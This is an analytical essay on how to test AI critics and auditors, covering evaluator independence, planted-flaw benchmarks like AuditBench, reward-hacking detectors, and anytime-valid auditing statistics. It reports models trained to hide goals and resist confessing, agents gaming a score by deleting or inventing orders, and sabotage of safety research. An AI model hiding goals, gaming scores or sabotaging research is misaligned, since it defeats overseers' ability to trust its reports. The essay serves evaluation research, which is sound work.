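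Readers have to take much of this work on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which covers much more than the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

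### How close this comes to the Gujarat rules

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard because donations fund its work, but it receives model access and computing tokens from AI companies. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only the computing and facilities.

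Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with that standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. A firm that invests so much alongside the company it evaluates has more to lose from a hostile report than a nonprofit does. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

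Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs its permission to return for another evaluation. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. None of these evaluators is known to have softened a finding to protect its access, and METR's reviews are evidence against such softening. But the incentive resembles the one in Gujarat, where an auditor who displeased a plant's operator could lose the next year's contract.

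The Gujarat rules removed that incentive by having someone else assign and pay the auditors. A public body or an independent fund could do the same for AI evaluators and the critics they use. It could also have a second team recheck a random part of each assessment, which would test the evaluators as well as the models. Companies would have to give the same access to every evaluator assigned to them, including the second team.

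## How well critics perform when the right answer is known

A second team that rechecks an assessment can show that two evaluators disagree, but not which one is right. Measuring a critic's accuracy requires targets with known faults, and the simplest way to create such targets is to plant the faults.

The tester copies work that appears sound, puts a flaw into some of the copies and keeps the others as controls. The critic examines all of them without knowing which are flawed. The tester then calculates the critic's recall from the flawed copies and its false alarm rate from the controls. A strict tester gives no credit when the critic flags a flawed copy for a reason other than the planted flaw.

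Many critics give a suspicion score instead of a verdict. Testers often summarise these scores with the AUROC, which *EvalDetectBench* also uses. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty target scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. It doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold for flagging a target, which makes it convenient for comparing critics. However, a user can't work out from it how many flags to expect or how many will be right.

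### Searching a model for a hidden goal

In 2025, Anthropic tested three auditing agents on models with planted misbehaviour. One agent, the investigator, had to discover a goal that researchers had trained a model to hide. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time. The agent often failed because it fixated on its first idea. When another agent ran many investigations and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of four human teams had found the goal in the same model.

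The gain from pooling is smaller than it looks. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Since the pooled version used many attempts, presumably they tended to fail in the same way, or the agent combining them sometimes failed to pick the right answer. Anthropic also used this model to develop the agent, which might do worse on other models.

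A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. But it also produced many other suspicious conversations, which a person had to review.

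### AuditBench

AuditBench is much broader, with 56 models that each hide one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others, such as giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned a model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

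| Tools the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three tools, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and Petri's records of the model | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

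Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the format of a chat. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the opening words of its reply. With user sampling, the model that praised Anthropic researchers kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the praising behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the versions with weaker training against confession. It rarely did so through chat alone.

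These tools were useless without a helper model to write a varied batch of inputs, partly because the agent made little use of them. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading the summaries of Petri's conversations, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviours it would normally have found. Honesty steering, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more truthful, often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time following these false leads.

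The agent sometimes guessed wrong even when it had good evidence. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A more capable agent might well avoid some of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as agents improve.

How the team had trained a model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest versions, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly not to confess it. On the hardest versions, which had learned from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points to what chat alone achieved. A developer who tested an auditing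 agent only on the easiest versions would greatly overrate it.

AuditBench also has no sound models, and it does not penalize the agent for wrong guesses. Its scores are therefore a generous form of recall, and they do not measure how often the agent would accuse a sound model. Since the agent's instructions call for ten guesses, it would presumably make ten false accusations against such a model.

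### Breaking a wrong program

Critics of computer programs are easier to score because a machine can check their counterexamples. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) presents REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs from programming contests. A model reads the contest problem and a wrong program, then writes a script that prints an input meant to make the program fail. A checker confirms that the input follows the problem's rules, runs the wrong program and a correct one on it, and compares their outputs.

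The errors were natural ones made by human contestants. To find subtle errors, the team preferred programs that had passed every official test before another contestant broke them, and it removed any that random inputs could break.

The best model found a working counterexample for less than 9% of the incorrect programs, although, judging by its rating, it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. It did hardly any better when it could also read a correct program. Sinha and colleagues concluded that finding a subtle error is sometimes harder for a model than solving the problem.

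Models have since become much better at this. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,525 faulty programs from another contest site, including 1,046 that had passed the standard tests before a person broke them. Without running any code, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1% of that harder group and the best model broke 77.0%. REFUTE used different programs, so comparing the scores doesn't measure progress exactly, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

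Every program in that collection is wrong, so a critic could get every verdict right by rejecting them all without reading them. Deng and colleagues therefore built a second test, USACO-Judge, with 300 correct programs and 600 incorrect ones. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small model, called about 87% of the programs in the first collection wrong, though it could break only 17% of the easier ones and 11% of the harder ones. On USACO-Judge, about 65% of its verdicts were correct, slightly fewer than if it had called every program wrong.

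The team then let this model run code and trained it to find counterexamples. Across both tests, it found counterexamples for 62.7% of the faulty programs, compared with 40.6% when it could run code but did not have the training. In a separate comparison, the team added a penalty for approving a faulty program. On the harder part of USACO-Judge, the penalty cut the share of faulty programs the model approved from about 11% to 7%, but raised its false alarm rate from about 23% to 37%.

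### Finding the error in an argument

Testers can't run a medical argument the way they can run code, so they compare a critic's explanation with an expert's. The FindTheFlaws datasets by Recchia and colleagues cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between tasks are still informative.

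On medical questions, where models had made the errors on their own, the best critic named the expert-identified error in 80.4% of the flawed solutions, while a clinician working alone did so in 34.4%. On graduate-level science questions, where experts had written the flawed solutions on purpose, the best critic named the first error in 69.1%. When o3 could compare the flawed solution with a correct one, it still named the first error in only 78.5%. Disagreement over where an argument first goes wrong probably explains part of the shortfall.

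The hardest task was to find the error in arguments with the right verdict on a program but the wrong reasons for it. The best critic found the error in 40.1% of them and a human expert in 26.4%. This is worrying for anyone who wants one model to check another's criticisms, as DeepSeek did, because the checker has to catch such arguments.

Newer critics still struggle with difficult proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 model-written proofs at the level of university courses and doctoral exams. The errors were the models' own rather than planted. The table shows how often four critics rejected sound proofs, how often they rejected flawed ones, and how often they rejected flawed ones for an acceptable reason.

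| Critic | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave a poor reason for about a quarter of the flawed proofs it rejected. When it rejected a sound proof, it had almost always treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom rejected a sound proof, but it accepted more than 60% of the flawed ones. Kong and colleagues kept mainly proofs that had received inconsistent verdicts from another model, so all these critics would probably do better on an ordinary set of proofs.

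Catching errors doesn't seem to be much easier than avoiding them when proofs are this hard, although Marro and colleagues concluded from their experiment that it is. GPT-5.5 was the best of the models at writing proofs and made relatively few reasoning errors in them, but it missed many such errors in the proofs it checked.

Training and repeated runs both improve critics. Kong and colleagues trained a much smaller model on experts' markings, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted a proof only if all eight runs approved it. On 94 proofs outside its training data, this critic rejected 85.0% of the flawed proofs and 20.6% of the sound ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 80.0% of the flawed proofs and 36.8% of the sound ones.

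### Recognising cheating in the record of a run

Critics also search run records for reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of honest and dishonest runs and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 records from six of those datasets. Each model estimated the probability that a record contained reward hacking. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, 0.962.

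The false alarm rates differed much more than the AUROCs. When the team counted any probability above 50% as a flag, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the honest records and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. GPT-5 Nano's probabilities were generally high, so a higher threshold would probably have suited it better. But a user without labelled records would have no good way to choose that threshold.

Performance was also lower on the two datasets that look most like real agents' work, which contain long runs with many tool calls. On these, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ from the others in their tasks and in how people labelled them, so the length of the runs may not be the cause.

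Training a critic on known cases didn't reliably prepare it for new ones. The team trained a small model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set. Its AUROC rose on five datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the largest.

A model's score can exceed its real progress because the model cheated or because it made mistakes that the score doesn't reflect. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) uses a task built to test whether critics can tell cheating from mistakes. An agent has to record how much of each order in a list was delivered, and its visible score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete. It can cheat by deleting unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without the evidence. But an agent that records the wrong quantities by mistake and marks every order complete also gets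 a perfect score.

The small model Llama 3.1 8B attempted the task 60 times. It tried to cheat in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35. A copy of the same model, used as the critic, caught 4 of the 14 cheating attempts and flagged none of the honest failures, for an AUROC of 0.64. With different instructions it caught 13, but it also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was far better at the task, caught 9 attempts and flagged 1 honest failure. Its AUROC was 0.80, but with so few cheating runs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.93. A simple program with two rules, one for each way of cheating, caught all 14 attempts and raised one false alarm.

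Kezendirane then scripted runs in which the agent cheated in a way that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. The agent added orders nobody had asked for and completed them, which raised the share of orders marked complete. Gemini flagged none of the 30 runs. It usually described what the agent had done but didn't treat it as manipulation, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

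In the larger of the two trials, the small model flagged all 25 of these runs and none of 25 honest failures. It would get a perfect score on a test that counted only verdicts, but its explanation for all 25 flags, that the agent had removed orders from the list, was false. A person who checked that explanation might well dismiss a correct flag.

Faults that someone has tried to hide are harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that people auditing deliberately corrupted research did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59. The best models did somewhat better, at about 0.74.

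### When faults are rare

Most of these tests contain far more faults than a user would expect in practice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 results are bad, and a critic has 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. It flags 18 of the 20 bad results and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only 18 of its 116 flags are right, or about 16%. In a test with 500 bad results and 500 sound ones, 450 of the same critic's 500 flags would be right, or 90%.

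If 20 of 1,000 results are bad, this critic's false alarm rate would have to be below about 1.8% for most of its flags to be right. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came close in the tests by Quan and colleagues, with a false alarm rate of 2.2%, but its recall fell on the long runs.

The base rate can also change which critic is most useful. If the rates in the table of proofs held for 1,000 proofs, 20 of them bad, GPT-5.5 would correctly flag about 15 bad proofs and wrongly flag about 207 sound ones. Claude Opus 4.8 would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 35. Kong and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 well above Opus 4.8 because their overall score gives sound and flawed proofs equal weight. A mathematician with time to check 40 flags might still prefer Opus 4.8, whereas someone who needs to catch as many bad proofs as possible would prefer GPT-5.5.

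A second critic can remove many of the wrong flags. If it has the same 90% recall and 10% false alarm rate, makes mistakes unrelated to the first critic's, and examines only the 116 flagged results, about 16 correct flags and 10 wrong ones will remain.

A critic's false alarms matter less when each one comes with an input on which the program is said to fail, and a machine can check that claim. Outside programming contests, though, there may be no correct program to compare outputs with, so someone has to decide what the output should have been.

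### Where planted flaws mislead

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to show one specific behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, while a bad tendency that develops in ordinary training may be more spread out. Recchia and colleagues likewise warn that errors people write on purpose may differ from those a deceptive model would make. The CriticGPT experiment provides some evidence of such a difference, since contractors preferred the critic's reviews to people's by a wider margin on planted bugs than on natural ones.

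People also can't plant kinds of flaw they haven't thought of. The two-rule program in Kezendirane's experiment missed every run that used the new way of cheating, but it would have looked close to perfect if the test had included only the two known ways.

An AI auditor starts each attempt afresh, but once a test is published, a newer model may have been trained on text about it, so a high score might come from memory. This risk applies to the hidden-goal model from 2025 and to AuditBench, whose creators released the models along with their training data. Private or new cases reduce the risk. Sinha and colleagues planned to keep adding recent programs, and Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge from contests held in 2026.

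Natural faults avoid some of these problems, but somebody has to find them first. Tu and colleagues measured BenchGuard's recall against issues that experts had already corrected, so a fault that both the experts and BenchGuard missed would not lower its score.

Controls that are assumed to be sound may have faults too. Suppose 5 of 100 controls contain a real fault that nobody has noticed, and a critic flags 4 of those along with 6 of the 95 sound ones. The measured false alarm rate would be 10%, when the true rate is about 6%. A better critic that flagged all 5 faulty controls and the same 6 sound ones would have a higher measured rate of 11%.

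The answer key used to score a critic can be wrong or incomplete. In *Beyond the Verdict*, some programs passed every official test but failed on a valid input that a critic produced. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit that found flaws in all six physics benchmarks it examined. In many cases, a model had solved the problem correctly and the reference solution was wrong. A tester who relied on that solution would count a critic's approval of the model's answer as a missed fault. Similarly, the underlying Llama model in AuditBench has oddities of its own, and an agent that reports one of them gets no credit.

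Testers can correct for this by examining each flag the critic raises on a control before counting it as an error. *Solvita* (2026) does this for a system that writes and tests contest programs. When the system rejects a program that the official tests accept, the researchers check whether its own tests exposed a failure that the official tests missed, and report how often this happens.

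## What it shows when a critic finds nothing

A critic's record on known faults matters most when the critic attacks a new model and finds nothing. Suppose a critic searches a coding model for a week and finds no faults, and the company concludes that the model is reliable. That claim is too vague for any search to refute, because even if the critic had found a crash, the company could have answered that the input was unusual or that one crash in a thousand is acceptable.

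### Stating a claim that can fail

The company could instead claim that, among bug reports from open-source Python projects, its model solves at least 90% of the tasks in every group that makes up at least 5% of the reports. That fixes the tasks and the threshold. The company should also specify in advance what the critic can see (the patches alone, or the model's reasoning too), how many cases it can try, and which cases are admissible. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the critic searched thoroughly.

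The definition of a group also matters. Suppose the model always gets the same result on the same task, and fails on 1% of tasks. Combining those failures with another 4% of tasks that it solves gives a 5% group with a success rate of 80%. If any collection of tasks counts as a group, the claim is false for almost any real model. A more useful claim covers only groups that someone can describe before seeing the results, such as bug reports about time zones.

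*Let the Abyss Stare Back* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a counterexample is admissible only if it preserves the meaning of the task. In the paper's system, DASES, one AI agent suggests ways to train an image classifier to name the shape in a picture, and another, the falsifier, builds test images to make the classifier fail. Each shape usually appears on its own kind of background in the training images, so the classifier can score well by relying on the background and ignoring the shape.

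The falsifier is allowed to put a circle on a background that usually appears with squares, because the picture still shows a circle. It may also blur the picture or break up the outline, as long as a person could still recognise the shape. If nobody could, a wrong answer would not be evidence against the classifier.

With a standard training method, the classifier scored 94.2% on ordinary validation images and 31.6% after the falsifier added its third set of tests. The paper labels these figures "predicted", so they are weak evidence of what happened, but the rule doesn't depend on them. Before the search begins, DASES also sets limits on several kinds of error, and a candidate must stay within all of them to survive. Li and colleagues conclude only that the final candidate withstood every admissible attack they could construct. They accept that a stronger critic might break it.

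For a coding model, the equivalent rule is that an input counts against a patch only if the task allows that input. There will still be disagreements where the task description is unclear, as there were between TestJack and Rajan's reviewing model over DeepSWE. But fixing the rule in advance at least stops the company from excluding an attack because it worked.

### Three hundred clean trials

If a model fails on 1% of tasks, the chance that it passes 300 randomly chosen tasks in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 such passes, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n random trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

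In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this reasoning to calculate how many prompts a safety test needs. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving none across all 520.

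These figures assume that the trials are independent. If 300 prompts consist of 25 variants of each of 12 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of just 0.1, the prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. The limit then rises from 1% to more than 3%.

A critic can also find a failure without refuting a claim about a rate. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A single harmful reply in 520 also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would usually produce about five. Kaur is right that the clean result is the stronger evidence here. Between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, however, a single harmful reply favours the higher rate, and does so slightly more strongly than a clean result favours the lower one.

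### Why the rule fails for chosen attacks

A critic chooses its tasks deliberately rather than at random. If the model nearly fails on a bug about dates, for example, the critic might try leap years next. The failure rate on these tasks isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, so 300 attempts without a failure don't show that the ordinary rate is below 1%. If the critic is good, its tasks are unusually hard, and the ordinary rate is probably lower than the rate on those tasks. If the critic is bad at finding weaknesses, all 300 attempts may have tested things that the model does well.

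The attempts aren't independent either, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial requires starting the search again with no memory of the first.

Letting the critic choose when to stop causes another problem. If it runs an ordinary statistical test after every case and stops as soon as the result looks significant, it will eventually find fault with even a sound model. Statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s, and one of them called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount this history in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. They cite a well-known study of "power posing", whose researchers checked for an effect after about 25 participants, then after 10 more, then 7, then 5. The lead author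 later disowned the conclusion, partly for this reason. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

An ordinary p-value is valid only for a fully specified design. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, point out that people who receive a dataset without being told how it was collected may be unable to calculate a p-value correctly. Someone using an adaptive critic has much the same problem.

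### Two opposed hypotheses

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid these problems by testing two hypotheses instead of the average failure rate. The model's hypothesis is that every group of inputs above a minimum size meets the threshold. The auditor's hypothesis is that its search will find a failing group within a set budget of cases and keep choosing failing groups from then on. Evidence against the model's hypothesis shows that the model has a serious weakness, while evidence against the auditor's hypothesis shows that the model has passed this particular audit.

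Both hypotheses can be false at once if the model has a weak group that this auditor would never find, in which case the model passes the audit despite its flaw.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, under one condition, the auditor's hypothesis is false exactly when the model's is true as the budget grows without limit, so passing the audit certifies the model. The condition is that the auditor's search eventually settles on groups below the threshold whenever a failing group exists. The proof follows because the search can settle on failing groups only if one exists, and the condition guarantees that it will if one does.

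An auditor can meet this condition if it keeps sampling widely and learns from the results to predict where the model fails, but not if it only tests ideas it already favours. The condition concerns the long run, so we can't use it to decide whether 40 or 4,000 cases are enough.

A second theorem shows that before the budget runs out, no valid test can correctly declare a pass more often than its permitted error rate, which is usually 5%. This is because an auditor that is about to find the weak group may have exactly the same record so far as one that never will. An audit can therefore end early with a failure but not with a pass.

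### A bettor's wealth

The e-process makes this work. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as the wealth of someone who bets against a hypothesis. The bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each result, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Nobody can expect to get rich at fair odds, so if the bettor does, that is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the critic suspects that the model's success rate in some group is only 0.7. Each result multiplies the critic's wealth by the probability of that result under the critic's suspicion, divided by its probability at the threshold:

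failure: 0.3/0.1 = 3

success: 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78

If the true rate is exactly 0.9, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1, so the critic gains nothing on average. If the true rate is higher, it loses on average. In either case, the chance that its wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so a critic that condemns the model only at that point will wrongly condemn it at most 5% of the time.

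Three straight failures bring the wealth to 27, which is enough. Four failures and five successes bring it to about 23, for example in this order:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Success | Failure | Success | Failure | Success | Failure | Success | Success | Failure |
| Wealth | 0.78 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 23.1 |

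The critic can switch groups after any result and stop at any time, and the 5% limit still holds. But it has to choose the group and the odds before it sees the result, and it has to draw the case at random from that group. Zhou and colleagues warn that when an auditor writes its own cases, the result describes the auditor's version of the population, which may differ from the real one. The need for random draws seriously restricts attackers like GPT-Red, which write every attack themselves.

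The result also depends on the odds the critic chooses. If the success rate in the group is 0.7, the critic will typically need about 20 cases. If it is 0.85, the group still fails the 0.9 threshold, but the critic's wealth will tend to shrink. If the critic starts by looking in the wrong place and sees twenty successes, its wealth falls below 0.01, and it then needs eight straight failures instead of three. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed versions that revise the suspected rate as results come in, or that spread the initial stake over many possible starting points.

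To show that a model has passed, the auditor bets the other way once the budget has run out. If it bets on a success rate of 0.99 against the same 0.9 threshold, each success multiplies its wealth by 1.1 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. Its wealth then takes 32 straight successes to reach 20, and a single failure cancels about 24 successes. With a budget of 40, the betting starts at case 40, so the model can't pass before case 71, although it could have failed after three cases.

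E-values, the single-batch form of the same measure, can also combine results from quite different experiments. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built POPPER, a system whose AI agents test scientific hypotheses this way. To test whether a certain gene regulates an immune protein, POPPER bet against the assumption that it doesn't. The first experiment found no evidence for the link and halved the wealth to 0.5. A later one raised it to 2.67, and the last raised it to 30.78. If the wealth had never reached the preset limit, POPPER would have left the hypothesis unvalidated rather than rejecting it.

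None of this protects against mistakes by the adjudicator, because the 5% limit covers only bad luck in the draw of cases. Suppose a model solves 92% of the tasks in a group, but the adjudicator wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers. The measured success rate is then about 87%, and the critic may refute a true claim.

### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. They simulated the model's results so they would know where it was weak. The success rate in chemistry fell below the 85% threshold by different amounts in three versions, and no subject fell below it in a fourth. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and the team repeated each audit 100 times.

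An auditor that knew the weak area in advance could refute the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 questions. An auditor that had to learn where the model failed did less well, but it found the weakness much more often than auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan. The paper highlights that audits can reach rigorous conclusions from as few as 20 observations. In the main experiments, conclusions that early must have been refutations, because the budget was 40 and no audit could have passed a model so soon.

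When the model had no weakness, every method usually passed it, and none reported a false one. The learning auditors took longer because they kept finding the hardest questions. The auditors with fixed plans often passed the flawed models too. Zhou and colleagues explain that these verdicts are mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits, but that readers could mistake them for proof of robustness.

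The team also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 of them fell below the 83% threshold. A random sample would probably have suggested that the system was fine. The best version of the learning auditor used the text to work out which categories to concentrate on. It showed that the system was not robust with fewer cases than any other auditor except one that knew the weak categories in advance.

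### When the critic is weak

A weak critic would find nothing even if the claim were false. An auditor that asks only easy questions can follow every rule of the betting game and still pass a dangerous model. The statistics prevent false accusations based on luck, but they don't improve the auditor's search.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, in which a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have detected a flaw if there were one. On this view, passing doesn't support a claim that would probably have passed even if it were false (*Statistical Significance Revisited*, 2026).

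The best reply is to measure the critic's power, another name for its recall, on planted faults with the same budget as in the real search. Kaur calls the share of faulty models in which the critic finds something q₁, and the share of acceptable models in which it does so q₀. When the critic finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model is faulty change by a factor of

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

The table applies this to a model with a 20% chance of being faulty before the search. The rates in the first and third rows are illustrative figures from Kaur.

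| Critic | q₁ | q₀ | Factor | Chance of a fault after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 2.7% |
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 0.89 | 18% |
| Flags almost everything | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 14% |

The first and third critics succeed equally often against faulty models, but when the first finds nothing, that is much stronger evidence that a model is sound. So a high attack success rate alone doesn't show how strongly a failed attack counts as evidence. Anthropic's investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of its runs. By the same arithmetic, a single run that found nothing would lower a 20% suspicion of a hidden goal only to 18%, even if the investigator never made a false accusation.

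One clean campaign by the first critic provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark when deciding whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%.

### How far to trust a measurement of power

Testers often measure power on very few cases. In Anthropic's test of its own audit, a person working with an auditing agent caught all three planted saboteurs. That is encouraging, but an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about 5% of the time. Anthropic sensibly limited its conclusion to overt saboteurs, the only kind it had planted.

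Power also depends on the kind of fault. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected. Real misses are especially useful because they don't depend on whether planted faults resemble natural ones. The measured power will also be too high if the new model recognises the test and the planted models didn't.

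Repeating the search helps less than it seems to. Kaur bases the amount of evidence a decision needs on how bad each possible mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, a clean result must cut the odds of a fault to a hundredth. Three independent campaigns by the first critic in the table would do this. But if the critic's misses all come from one blind spot, the second and third campaigns would add nothing, and the regulator would do better with a different critic.

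### Reporting the verdict with the critic's power

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. It added that this was not enough to conclude that models would never do so in real use, partly because the models could tell its tests from real use when asked. A reader also needs to know how often the same tests catch a model that does sabotage research.

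Kaur proposes that anyone who reports that a critic found nothing should also publish how often it found problems in tests on faulty and acceptable models, along with the kind of harm, the method of attack, and the number and type of trials. AI companies routinely build models that could serve as the faulty examples, but according to Kaur, almost none publish how often their attacks on these models succeed.

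For the coding model, a useful report might state that the critic could read the patches and the source code, tried 250 cases, and found no group with a success rate below 90%. It would also state that, with the same budget, the critic found a planted weakness in 18 of 20 models where the success rate in one group was 70%, and in 5 of 20 where it was 85%, and wrongly reported a weakness in 1 of 20 sound models. An engineer could infer that a large weakness of the planted kind is much less likely than before. The odds of a small one would have fallen by only about a fifth, so the engineer would still have good reason to test the groups that matter most to their project.
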